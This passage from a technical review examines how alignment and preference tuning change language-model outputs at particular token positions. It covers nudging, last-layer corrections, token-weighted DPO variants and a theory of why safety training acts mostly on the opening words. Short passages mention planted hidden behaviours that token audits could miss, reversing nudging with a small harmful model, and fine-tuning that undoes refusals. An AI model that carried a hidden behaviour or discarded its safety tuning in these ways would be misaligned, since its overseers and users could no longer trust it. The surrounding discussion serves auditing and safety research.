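*NUDGING* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) applied token swaps to the behaviour that alignment tuning is meant to produce. In its method, also called nudging, a small tuned model supplies occasional words to a much larger base model, without using the tuned version of the larger model.

They first looked for a way to predict where tuning makes a difference. Using the same definition of a shifted position as Lin and colleagues, they found that base models are less certain at these positions. When the base model's most probable token had a probability below 0.1, the tuned model's most probable token was different more than 90% of the time. The base model's top probability was below 0.5 at only 11% of positions, but these included over 80% of the shifted ones.

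Nudging uses this pattern to decide when to switch models. The base model writes until the probability of its top token falls below a threshold, which was 0.3 or 0.4 in the main experiments. The small tuned model then adds one word, and the base model continues. Each time, the small model also generates a few tokens ahead. If it reaches the marker that ends an answer, the method keeps the small model's ending and stops.

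The researchers tested three families of models on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. They also tried the approach of Lin and colleagues, in which a base model gets a prompt with three example answers:

| Average score | Llama-2 | Gemma-2 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large base model | 33.8 | 12.4 | 28.9 |
| Small tuned model | 42.5 | 55.7 | 31.3 |
| Large base model with example answers | 47.6 | 59.8 | 16.2 |
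| Large base model with nudging | 57.9 | 70.3 | 40.8 |
| Large tuned model | 56.7 | 74.4 | 39.2 |

The small tuned model usually supplied only about 10% of the final tokens, and about 5% for Gemma-2. Most of these were formatting or linking words such as "Great", "1." and "Here". The combination scored well above the small model alone, so the small model can't have supplied most of the skill. On one task, joining the last letters of several words, the large Gemma-2 base model scored 6.7% and the small tuned model 4.7%, but together they scored 86%. Using a larger base model helped a lot, while using a larger tuned model brought little benefit.

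The gain over the plain base model exaggerates what the borrowed words contribute. A base model given only a question may fail because it doesn't reply in a usable form. Example answers alone raised Gemma-2's score from 12.4 to 59.8, and nudging added about another ten points for Gemma-2 and Llama-2. On open-ended requests, where GPT-4o rated the answers, example answers did slightly better than nudging for two of the three model families.

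Nudging also made the base models' answers to dangerous requests safer, according to the same judge. Fei and colleagues point out that someone could use the method in reverse, with a small model trained to be harmful. They leave open how well nudging works for complex instructions with several parts, or for models whose tuning included specialised training in mathematics or code.

The switching rule is attractive to an auditor because it needs only the base model. But it flags positions where the base model is uncertain, and tuning does not always change those. If 6% of positions in a text are shifted and the rule catches 80% of them while flagging 11% of all positions, more than half of its flags are false alarms. It would also miss changes at positions where the base model was confident, and the Qwen results show that training can make such changes. A developer planting a hidden behaviour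 would have no reason to restrict it to positions where the base model was uncertain.

### How an opening narrows the rest of an answer

If a few words are enough to change a whole answer, they must affect what the base model writes after them. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, studied this by measuring how many continuations stay plausible as a model writes. Their measure, the branching factor, is

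$$B(x) = \exp\left( \frac{1}{N}\, H(y_{1:N} \mid x) \right)$$

where $H$ is the entropy, or total uncertainty, of the model's answers to prompt $x$, and $N$ is their length in tokens. A branching factor of 12 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

Alignment tuning reduced the branching factor two- to fivefold overall, and most sharply at the start of an answer, where it could fall from about 12 to 1.2. To find out whether a few words could produce this effect, the researchers repeated the nudging experiment with the tuned Llama-3-8B supplying words to the base Llama-3-70B. Most of the nudges came early, and the base model's branching factor dropped rapidly after them. Yang and colleagues suggest that alignment tuning steers a model towards stylistic openings such as "Sure", after which the base model already has a narrow range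 of likely continuations.

A second experiment shows that tuning alone does not cause the narrowing. The branching factor usually falls as a model writes, even when the prompt is random characters. When the researchers replaced the start of a model's text with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued from its own words. This happened in both base and tuned models. A model's own text therefore narrows its later choices, while tuning lowers the starting level and makes the early fall steeper. The narrowing may help explain why Lin and colleagues found that base and tuned models agree more towards the end of an answer, since two models have less room to disagree when each gives nearly all the probability to one token.

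The branching factor also measures only how many options there are, so a base model that has become as predictable as a tuned one may still give a different answer. For example, "Sure" and "Sorry" might both lead to narrow continuations, one helpful and the other a refusal.

Unlike the other experiments on assistants, this study also separates preference tuning from SFT. On a story-writing task, SFT cut the branching factor of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 by 42.3%, and DPO cut it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO had the larger effect, with a cut of 25.6% compared with 14.9% for SFT. In models from another open project, SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or PPO lowered it further to about 2.17. Repeated rounds of DPO on newly generated answers avoided part of this reduction. Preference tuning thus narrows outputs beyond what SFT does, by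 an amount that depends on the model and the training recipe.

Yang's doctoral dissertation *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), which includes this work, also uses swaps for a practical purpose. A method called BACO switches between a base model and its tuned version token by token, to recover some of the base model's variety while keeping the tuned model's quality.

None of these studies swapped tokens between an SFT model and the DPO or RLHF model trained from it. Their results on assistants therefore apply to alignment tuning as a whole, and we don't know how many swapped tokens it would take to reproduce or undo the effects of preference tuning alone.

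### Reproducing alignment in the last layer

Nudging can leave the impression that alignment tuning adds only a style of writing. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tested this by restricting which part of the base model could change. A language model processes a text through many layers and ends with a vector $h_t$ at each position. A final linear layer, the matrix $W_b$, turns this vector into logits. The researchers froze everything except the final layer and added a correction to it:

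$$\text{logits}_t = (W_b + \Delta W_b)\, h_t$$

The correction $\Delta W_b$ is trained to make the base model's next-token probabilities match those of the tuned model. It can change how the model converts its internal state into words, but not how it combines information from different parts of the text. The researchers call whatever the correction can reproduce "superficial knowledge".

For Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters, the results were:

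| Test | Base model | Base model with new final layer | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Most harmful rating on dangerous requests | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Truthful and informative answers | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| School mathematics | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |

For the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models together, the new layer recovered all of the improvement in safety and toxicity, 78% of the improvement in truthfulness and 58% of the improvement in mathematics. It recovered less of the mathematics improvement in other model families, about a quarter for Mistral and somewhat over a third for Qwen. It brought the divergence from the tuned model close to zero in the first ten or so tokens of an answer, but later tokens were harder to match.

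The evidence for the safety result is narrow because the training and test questions, though different, came from the same four datasets. A correction could get a perfect score by learning to open with a refusal whenever a request resembled those in the datasets. The experiment shows that changing the last layer is enough for this test, but it doesn't show that safety training in general amounts to only such a change.

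The researchers also extracted a logit-based version of the correction that they could attach to other models. Fine-tuning had raised the tuned Llama-2's rate of the most harmful answers from 0% to 96%, and attaching the correction lowered it to 8%.

In one example, correcting the last layer did not give the base model the right arithmetic. The task was to find the total cost of several pastries, and both the tuned model and the corrected base model correctly worked out the parts as $204, $160 and $330. The tuned model added them to get $694, while the corrected base model used the same step-by-step layout but wrote $894. At the first digit of the total, the tuned model preferred "6" and the base model preferred "8". In a token-by-token comparison, this is one changed position out of more than a hundred, but the model has to do the addition to get it right.

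### Why few tokens do not mean a simple change

The pastry example illustrates a general problem. Counting the tokens that differ in an answer measures how much the output changed, but the complexity of the change depends on the rule that picks those tokens for every possible prompt.

In the Qwen experiment, that rule was the entire RLVR model. The researchers had to run it at every position to calculate the divergence, including the 96% of positions where they made no effective change. Nobody could list the 38 tokens in advance and insert them in a new answer, because the right tokens depend on the problem and on what the base model has written so far.

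Even a few tokens can carry a lot of information. The choice of 38 positions in an answer of about 1,000 tokens conveys roughly 230 bits, and picking one of three candidates at each position adds about 60. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which takes only 10 bits to specify. In principle, swaps from a model that can produce the answer could be enough to lead another model to it, even if each borrowed token looked ordinary. There is no evidence that this happened, but the small number of swaps doesn't rule it out. The finding that most replacements came from the base model's top three doesn't either, since a long series of choices among likely options can still lead to an unlikely result.

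A changed token can also matter more when it comes early, because later tokens depend on it. Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and tuning changes the first word of the answer from "No" to "Yes". The base model may then write every later sentence to justify that word. Only one position shows a large divergence, but the advice has reversed, and getting the first word right requires medical knowledge. In an audit, one changed token at the start of an answer could deserve more attention than fifty changed tokens that only affect tone.

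Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose a measure that separates these questions: the length of the shortest program that brings a model up to a given score. A program that performs the Qwen team's swaps has to include the RLVR model or something that can replace it. Stored at two bytes per weight, that model takes up about 64 gigabytes. This is only an upper limit, since a much shorter program might reach the same score, but swapping only a few tokens does not lower it. In Vergara-Browne and colleagues' experiments, getting the best performance from a pretrained model usually took programs of megabytes to gigabytes, while far shorter programs reached the same performance after post-training. This suggests that post-training can contribute substantially even when the ability was already accessible in the base model.

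Some changes appear to be simple, based on experiments that restricted the rule for making them, not on token counts. Nudging replaced the large tuned model with a much smaller one and a single threshold on the base model's confidence, and still reproduced most of the behaviour of an assistant. The final-layer experiment restricted the change to one matrix and reproduced refusals, but not all of the mathematics. A simple rule therefore reproduces most of the change in tone, format and the refusal of obviously harmful requests. The swaps show that a few positions are decisive for reasoning, but the only rules known to find those positions and fill them correctly rely on another capable model.

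## Training experiments that locate the preference signal

Comparisons of finished models have mostly measured alignment tuning as a whole. Training experiments can isolate preference tuning, because they start from an SFT or instruction-tuned model and add only preference data. Researchers change how much each token in that data counts, train the model, and compare it with one trained with all tokens weighted equally. If the model does as well without some of the tokens, those tokens weren't necessary for that result.

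### How DPO's reward divides among tokens

In the reward formula of Rafailov and colleagues, the only part that differs between two answers to the same prompt is $\beta$ times the log ratio of tuned to reference probability. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so this part of the reward is too:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat{r}_t, \qquad \hat{r}_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

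The term $\hat{r}_t$ is the implicit reward of the token at position $t$. It is positive if training has made the token more likely in its context and negative if less likely. The DPO loss depends only on the margin, which is the sum of these rewards over the preferred answer minus their sum over the rejected one.

Suppose a user asks which planet is the largest. The preferred answer is "The largest planet is Jupiter." and the rejected answer names Saturn instead. With $\beta = 0.1$, the terms might be:

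| Answer | Token | Reference model | Tuned model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | The | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Both | largest | 0.50 | 0.55 | +0.010 |
| Both | planet | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Both | is | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Preferred | Jupiter | 0.30 | 0.90 | +0.110 |
| Preferred | . | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.005 |
| Rejected | Saturn | 0.30 | 0.03 | −0.230 |
| Rejected | . | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

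The margin is about 0.35, and the two planet names account for 98% of it. The first four words have the same context in both answers, so their terms cancel exactly, however training changes them. But many small terms could add up to the same margin.

Published examples differ on whether DPO's implicit reward is concentrated on a few tokens. In *SparsePO*, Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train GPT2-Large, a small early language model, to write positive film reviews. The implicit reward was highest at a few words, some of which expressed an opinion, such as "pretty" (in "pretty good") and "weak". Other isolated tokens also had high values for no obvious reason. By contrast, *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which DPO assigned nearly uniform rewards across a pair of answers, although it gave lower rewards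 to several wrong tokens. Each is a single example, so neither shows what is typical.

The per-token values are also hard to interpret. *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) weights each token based on the size of its implicit reward and the reference model's uncertainty. Only 33.6% of the tokens in the top fifth by weight early in training were still there at the end, compared with 20% expected by chance. Implicit rewards also fluctuated more during training where the reference model was uncertain, so a large value may be partly noise. The division among tokens is not unique either, because shifting reward from one token to its neighbour leaves the total unchanged. An auditor can calculate $\hat{r}_t$ for any text from the two models, but a high value doesn't prove that the token was the reason people preferred the answer.

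### Training on part of the tokens

SparsePO learns which tokens to use during training. Small added networks take the reference model's internal state at each token and produce weights for the token's reward and its KL penalty. Many of these weights are exactly zero. In the film-review experiment, about 20% of tokens had a nonzero reward weight at the start of training, and as many as 80% did by the end.

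Christopoulou and colleagues got the best results with 60% to 80% of the weights at zero for helpful and harmless dialogue, but with only 20% to 40% at zero for summaries and code. They suggest the difference arises because one toxic term can make an answer unacceptable, while a program has to be correct throughout.

SparsePO did not consistently outperform DPO. Dialogue training with either method lowered a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model's average score on tests of reasoning and instruction-following, from 7.22 to 6.65 with SparsePO and to 5.74 with DPO. With the code model StarCoder-1B, SparsePO solved more problems than DPO within 100 attempts on one benchmark (64.8% against 62.4%) and fewer on another (42.7% against 46.3%).

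Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *ConfPO*, used a simpler rule. They keep a token only if the model in training gives it a probability no higher than the average for its answer. This kept about 40% of tokens at the start of training, rising to 45% for Mistral-7B and 49% for Llama-3-8B. They mainly applied the rule to SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model and scores an answer by its average log-probability per token. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two sets of questions for which another language model judges whether an answer beats a standard competitor's. These are the win rates, with AlpacaEval adjusted for answer length:

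| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, all tokens | AlpacaEval 2, selected tokens | Arena-Hard, all tokens | Arena-Hard, selected tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B after SFT | 27.1% | 28.9% | 13.8% | 16.9% |
| Llama-3-8B after SFT | 27.0% | 28.3% | 21.1% | 23.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 37.0% | 39.1% | 21.0% | 22.4% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 48.8% | 49.1% | 32.6% | 32.8% |

With DPO in place of SimPO, the rule raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 18.1% to 23.3% for the Mistral SFT model and from 25.4% to 29.4% for the Llama one. That comparison is less well controlled, because the researchers used public releases for the ordinary DPO models instead of training their own.

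Two control experiments show that the choice of tokens matters. When Yoon and colleagues kept the same share of tokens at random, the AlpacaEval win rates of the two SFT models fell to 23.3% and 24.0%, lower than with training on all tokens. When they kept only the tokens the model was confident about, it learned to tell preferred from rejected answers by those tokens, but its win rate did not improve. A model can therefore learn to separate the two answers in a pair without getting better at answering.

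These results fit Fei and colleagues' finding that alignment tuning mostly matters where the base model is uncertain. But 40% to 49% of tokens is at least five times the share of shifted positions that Lin and colleagues found. Unlikely tokens also produce larger gradients, so the discarded half accounted for less than half of the effect on the weights.

*Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* (Dong, 2025) looked for the best share of tokens to train on, ranking them by how far the reference model's log-probability differed from that of the model being trained. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model and a 10-billion-parameter reference, the win rate on Arena-Hard was 18.7% when training used the top 20% of tokens, 22.5% with 40%, 20.9% with 60% and 19.3% with 80%. Ordinary DPO reached 13.4%, but its reference was the small SFT model. With a small reference model, the selective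 method reached only 14.5%. Most of the apparent gain therefore came with the larger reference model and can't be credited to leaving tokens out.

### Lighter penalties for useful tokens

A rejected answer may be mostly correct, yet DPO pushes down every token in it. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, tried to protect the useful parts with a method they call gradient-aligned weighting. For each rejected token, they calculate the gradient, which is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that token more likely. They then compare it with the gradient for the preferred answer in the same pair, and with the average gradient for all preferred answers. The higher of the two similarities is the token's score $s_t$. A high score means that penalizing the token would also make preferred behaviour less likely, so the token gets a lower weight:

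$$w_t = \sigma\left( -\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'} |s_{t'}|} \right)$$

The fraction lies between −1 and 1, so every weight is between 0.27 and 0.73. Ordinary DPO gives every token a weight of 1. The method drops no tokens and doesn't change how preferred answers are treated, but its average weight of 0.489 roughly halves the penalty on rejected answers.

The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from its SFT checkpoint on about 209,000 preference pairs. Across 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, code and question answering, the average score was 39.86 before training, 41.02 after DPO and 41.99 with the new weights. The weighted model scored below DPO on three of the benchmarks, most clearly on GPQA's science questions (29.8 against 33.3). The weighted run also used a learning rate five times higher than the DPO run, so the one-point average gain may not be due to the weights.

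A second experiment used the same learning rate for both methods and varied $\beta$. When the researchers lowered $\beta$ to 0.002, which lets the model move much further from the reference, DPO lost nearly all its performance. The weighted method rose to 47.82, higher than DPO scored at any $\beta$ they tried.

Two controls tested whether the choice of tokens was responsible. Giving every rejected token the same weight of 0.489 produced an average score of 45.73, and random weights produced 44.46. Much of the benefit at this setting therefore came from penalizing rejected answers less, regardless of which tokens were down-weighted. The gradient-based choice added another 2.1 points, more than half of which came from a single coding benchmark, where the score was 75.4 instead of 62.4.

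In the three examples that Dutulescu and colleagues print, the weights tend to be highest where a rejected answer first goes wrong, and lower on the tokens that follow from the mistake. In one example, the user had asked for only data, so the marker that opened a code block broke the instruction, and it received a high weight. The same marker received a low weight in an answer to a prompt without that instruction. A token's importance depended on its context, as in the Qwen team's study of RLVR.

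### Cutting off the ends of answers

Qi and colleagues tested position directly. They cut every preferred and rejected answer to the same fraction of its length and trained on what remained. They trained reward models based on Gemma-2B with three preference datasets, and tested how often each model ranked the better of two complete answers higher on RewardBench, a standard test set. They also used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the Skywork data and measured its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2:

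| Part of each answer kept | Reward model, Skywork | Reward model, UltraFeedback | Reward model, RLHFlow | DPO model, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 75.9% | 73.9% | 66.0% | 24.9% |
| First 50% | 75.9% | 73.3% | 72.2% | 25.2% |
| First 40% | 76.4% | 71.9% | 69.7% | 24.9% |
| First 33% | 70.0% | 70.2% | 62.4% | 23.5% |
| First 25% | 69.9% | 63.6% | 55.6% | 21.1% |

Discarding half of each answer barely hurt performance, and sometimes improved it. But DPO on only the first quarter of each answer, which is 100 tokens of a 400-token answer, produced no gain over the original Llama model's win rate of 21.5%. The signal in these data evidently extends well beyond the opening words, so the result does not support a claim about the first five or ten tokens.

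The totals also combine changes in opposite directions. Training on the first 40% of each Skywork answer raised the reward model's accuracy on reasoning from 70.4% to 81.0% but lowered its accuracy on ordinary chat from 80.7% to 70.4%. The end of the answer seems to have contained useful information for chat, even though one might expect tone and opening words to matter most there.

Cutting answers short might help partly because the start of an answer is less predictable than the rest. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) found that opening tokens have much lower log-probabilities, and argues that later tokens dilute their contribution because DPO counts all tokens equally and most tokens come later. The beginning may also be enough because quality is similar throughout an answer. If a writer misunderstands the question, both halves will show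 it, and a model could learn the preference from either. Every shortened dataset kept the beginning, so the experiment doesn't show whether the second half alone would have worked as well.

Qi and colleagues also swapped tokens between an SFT model and the DPO model trained from it, a comparison missing from the swap experiments on assistants. In one version, the DPO model wrote the first tokens and the SFT model finished the answer. In another, the DPO model supplied a token only where the KL divergence between the two models exceeded a threshold. For a given total divergence from the SFT model, both methods scored higher on a reward model than blending the two models' predictions at every position. This is direct evidence that the positions where DPO changes predictions most are an efficient source of reward. It doesn't show how few tokens would reproduce the DPO model's whole improvement,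 and a reward model may give an answer a higher score because it opens well.

The researchers warn that their shortcut, training on shortened answers, may improve a model's scores while leaving it further from what people value.

### Removing the most frequent tokens

Lists of shifted tokens contain many everyday words, which can suggest that preference tuning acts mainly through common words. In *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested how much information about preferences the most common tokens contain. They counted the tokens in a sample of training answers and marked a token type as frequent if it made up more than 0.2% of the total. For Llama 3, this gave 50 types, including "the", "and", "is", commas, line breaks and the asterisks that produce bold text. Together, these types made up 36% of the tokens in held-out answers.

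The researchers then took pairs of answers that people had compared, from a dataset of conversations released by the AI company Anthropic. They had an existing reward model, PairRM, rank edited versions of the answers, and checked how often it agreed with the human choice. Guessing would give 50%:

| What the reward model read | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Full answers | 67.8% |
| Frequent tokens only | 51.7% |
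| Answers without the frequent tokens | 61.4% |
| Answers without an equal number of random tokens | 56.7% |

The 51.7% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a string of articles, commas and prepositions is unlike a reward model's usual input. Saini and colleagues acknowledge that the edits also removed length, context and coherence. The last two rows make a fairer comparison because both versions lost the same number of tokens. Removing frequent tokens did less harm than removing random ones, so frequent tokens gave the reward model less information about human preferences than the average token did.

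This counts against the idea that the most common words carry the signal, but stylistic words are not necessarily among the most common. "However", "sorry", "Thank" and "cannot", which were prominent in the lists of Lin and colleagues, are not among the 50 masked types for Llama 3. They are fairly common but much rarer than "the", so they stayed in the answers that reached 61.4%. The study therefore leaves open whether refusals, greetings and hedges carry much of the signal. It does cover some formatting, such as bold text and line breaks, but bold text is probably rare in these conversations, which date from 2022.

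Saini and colleagues also trained models with the frequent tokens left out of the DPO score but kept in the text, so the model still processed them as context. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 50.4% to 53.1% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 49.7% to 52.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and scores on Arena-Hard rose by between one and two points. However, the result for Llama depended heavily on how many token types were masked. Masking only the 25 most frequent types lowered the win rate to 48.2%, and masking 100 lowered it to 42.7%, both worse than ordinary DPO. If the most common tokens were just noise, masking the top 25 should have helped a little. This sensitivity makes the training result weaker evidence than the comparison with human choices.

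### What success on selected tokens can establish

The successful methods select different tokens. ConfPO keeps the less probable half of an answer's tokens, truncation keeps the first half, and frequency masking keeps the roughly 60% that belong to rarer types. These sets overlap, since opening words and rare words both tend to be hard to predict, but each method discards many tokens that another keeps. The most likely explanation is that preference data are redundant, so several different subsets are enough to learn from. The equal-weight control in the GAW-PO study suggests that training on fewer tokens can also help by making the updates gentler.

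Training on a subset of tokens can also change the model's predictions at other positions, since all positions share the same weights. And even if half the tokens would have been enough to learn from, a model trained on all of them may change at many more positions. To find out whether ordinary preference tuning changes predictions only at the selected tokens, researchers would have to compare both trained models, position by position, with the model they started from.

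The results also depend on the benchmark. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard use a language model to judge answers, and the judge may respond strongly to tone, layout and a confident opening. If so, training on the tokens that set the style can be enough to raise the score, even if the model learns nothing from the rest of the content. Judged benchmarks can also disagree with one another. Compared with ordinary DPO, the token-weighting method of Zhao and colleagues raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 40.8% to 50.6%, but lowered its score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversations, from 8.2 to 6.9 out of 10.

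Tests with checkable answers are less open to this objection, and they give weaker support for using only a few tokens. GAW-PO improved results on such tests while keeping every token, and SparsePO worked best on code when it kept most tokens.

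## Mathematical accounts of why early tokens change most

The measured changes from preference tuning are usually largest in the opening words, most clearly when a model learns to refuse harmful requests, even though the formulas for preference tuning do not single those words out. *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) attributes this to the reward, because training acts on the tokens that affect whether an answer turns out harmful, and in a refusal those come first. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to the base model, which already predicts the later tokens of a refusal so well that it has little to learn from them.

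### Expected harm as an answer unfolds

Young assumes a function $\mathrm{Harm}(y)$ that gives every complete answer a score from 0 to 1 and depends only on the text. For a fixed prompt, training minimizes

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta}[\mathrm{Harm}(y)] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\theta \,\|\, P_{\mathrm{base}})$$

where $P_\theta$ is the model in training, $P_{\mathrm{base}}$ is the model it started from (normally the SFT model), and $\lambda$ is the weight on avoiding harm. This is the RLHF objective with harm as a negative reward and $\beta = 1/\lambda$.

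The analysis follows one quantity through the answer, the expected harm after $t$ tokens:

$$h_t = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}(y) \mid y_1, \dots, y_t]$$

Expected harm is the average harm score if the model finished the same partial answer many times. Suppose it is 0.30 before the first token. The model then opens with "Sure" 30% of the time, which raises expected harm to 0.93, and with "Sorry" 70% of the time, which lowers it to 0.03. The average of these two values, weighted by their probabilities, is still 0.30. A sequence whose average next value always equals its current value is called a martingale.

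The jump at position $t$ is $\Delta_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$, and an answer's harm score is the starting average plus all of its jumps. Jumps at different positions are uncorrelated, so the variance of harm is the sum over positions of $I_t = \mathbb{E}[\Delta_t^2]$, which Young calls the harm information at position $t$. In the example, the harm information at the first token is 0.17. If every answer is either harmful (1) or harmless (0), the total variance is 0.21, so the first token accounts for 81% of it.

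Young's main theorem divides the gradient of expected harm among positions:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}(y)] = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[ \mathrm{Cov}_{y_t \mid y_{<t}}\big( h_t,\; \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \big) \Big]$$

The second term in the covariance is the score function, the direction to move the weights to make token $y_t$ more likely. A position contributes to the gradient only if the choice of token there is correlated with how harmful the full answer is.

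The proof starts from the standard identity that the gradient equals the average of $\mathrm{Harm}(y)$ times the score of the whole answer. Both factors are sums over positions, so their product pairs every jump with every token's score. The score at position $t$ times an earlier jump averages to zero, because the jump is already fixed when the model samples token $t$ and the score averages to zero. The score times a later jump also averages to zero, because later jumps average to zero whichever token the model samples at $t$. This leaves only the products of each token's score with the jump at the same position.

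This argument is not specific to harm, language or early tokens. *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (2026) applies the same identity to robots that learn from success or failure and lists it among standard results.

### A two-token example

Suppose an answer has two tokens and the first alone decides whether it is harmful. The model picks the harmful opening with probability 0.3. Let $z$ be the logit of that opening, so that the score is the derivative of each token's log-probability with respect to $z$:

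| First token | Probability | Expected harm | Score | Product of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening | 0.3 | 1 | +0.7 | 0.21 |
| Refusal | 0.7 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |

Because the score averages to zero, the covariance is the sum of the products, $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$. Raising $z$ slightly would increase expected harm at a rate of 0.21 per unit, so training lowers $z$. At the second token, expected harm is already 1 or 0, and the model's choice of word doesn't change it, so the covariance and the gradient on that token's logit are both zero.

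### The harm horizon

The general form of this result concerns a position $k$ and two equivalent conditions:

- $I_t = 0$ at every position $t > k$.
- There is a function $g$ of the first $k$ tokens such that $\mathrm{Harm}(y) = g(y_1, \dots, y_k)$ with probability 1.

The smallest such $k$ is the harm horizon. If either condition holds, every position after $k$ contributes exactly zero to the gradient of expected harm. Young concludes that ordinary alignment training leaves later positions unchanged, and that this is the best solution to the objective rather than a failure of training.

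The condition is strict because a language model gives every token some probability, however small, so "with probability 1" covers every text the model could write. A single text that begins with a refusal and then supplies the dangerous instructions would violate it. For any realistic harm score, the exact horizon would lie close to the end of the answer.

The practical argument therefore rests on an approximate version. If $G_t$ is the contribution of position $t$ to the gradient, Young proves that

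$$\|G_t\|^2 \le \bar{F}\, I_t$$

where $\bar{F}$ is an upper limit on how strongly the token probabilities at any position respond to the weights. Little harm information means a small gradient, but the limit falls slowly because it depends on the square root of $I_t$. A position with a hundredth of the harm information can still have a tenth of the gradient.

For an outcome that is either 0 or 1 and currently has probability $P$, *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* gives $P(1-P)$ as the variance that all later positions together account for. After "Sorry" in the earlier example, this is $0.03 \times 0.97$, or about 0.03. If harm has a probability of 0.999 after five tokens, the remaining variance is about 0.001. The opening of a refusal can therefore come close to a horizon, in the sense that little variance remains after it.

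The theorem also describes an average over answers the model writes. Reinforcement learning estimates that average from a limited sample, so a single update can change the second token in the toy example even though such changes cancel in the long run. DPO learns from fixed pairs of answers, and its loss has a term for every token in both. Young includes DPO among the methods the analysis covers, but the zero-gradient theorem does not apply to DPO's updates because the cancellation requires answers sampled from the model being trained.

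### How the KL penalty holds other positions still

The model's predictions at a position can change even when the gradient there is zero, because updates for other positions alter the shared weights. The KL penalty discourages these side effects.

The best possible solution to the penalized objective shows this exactly. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) states the standard result for one token $v$ in context $s$:

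$$\log \frac{\pi^*(v \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v \mid s)} = \frac{Q(s,v) - V(s)}{\beta}$$

Here $Q(s,v)$ is the value of continuing optimally after token $v$, counting both the final reward and the later KL penalty, and $V(s)$ is a kind of average of $Q$ over the reference model's possible tokens. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) describes how to compute these values backwards from the end of the answer. If every token at a position has the same value, $Q$ equals $V$ and the logarithm is zero. The best model then keeps the reference model's probabilities, because any change would add to the penalty and bring no extra reward.

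In the two-token example with $\lambda = 2$, the best model picks the harmful opening 5.5% of the time instead of 30%. Its second token has the same probabilities as before.

Young extends this to trained models by showing that, at the end of training, the KL divergence at position $t$ is at most of order $\lambda^2 I_t$. The proof assumes that $\lambda$ is small, which means a strong KL penalty, and that each position has its own parameters. The result is only an upper limit, so a position with a lot of harm information need not change much.

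Real models share parameters across positions, and Young shows in an appendix that late positions can therefore change even past the horizon. Young proves that these changes are uncorrelated with harm, and predicts that they will not make the model more likely to abandon a harmful answer it has begun. But Young assumes that harm is constant past the horizon, so any change there would be uncorrelated with it. The proof therefore doesn't show whether "Sorry" becomes more likely at a late position.

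The Qwen team's DAPO model was trained without a KL penalty and still changed little at most positions, so the penalty is not the only cause.

### A penalty for failing to recover

Young's remedy is to give later positions a gradient of their own by adding a term to the objective:

$$\mu\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}\left[ \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} \big( 1 - P_\theta(y_t \in R \mid y_{<t}) \big) \right]$$

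$Q$ is a source of harmful partial answers, and $R$ is a set of recovery tokens, such as "Sorry", that signal the model is stopping a harmful answer. $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\gamma \le 1$ reduces it at later positions. Past the horizon, the best solution adds $\mu\gamma^{t-1}$ to the log-odds of a recovery token. If the starting model gives these tokens a 1% chance after a harmful opening, $\mu = 5$ with $\gamma = 1$ raises it to 60%. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the chance at the twentieth token is about 2%.

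The penalty rewards recovery words whether or not the response ends safely, so a model could satisfy it by writing "Sorry" and then continuing with the instructions. Young presents the formula as a theoretical basis for training on examples of recovery but does not test it experimentally. Other researchers have tried such training with some success.

The remedy is also hard to reconcile with the horizon. If the first few tokens fixed the harm score, a later apology could not lower it. Recovery is worth training only if later tokens can still change the score, and in that case the ordinary objective has a gradient at those positions too.

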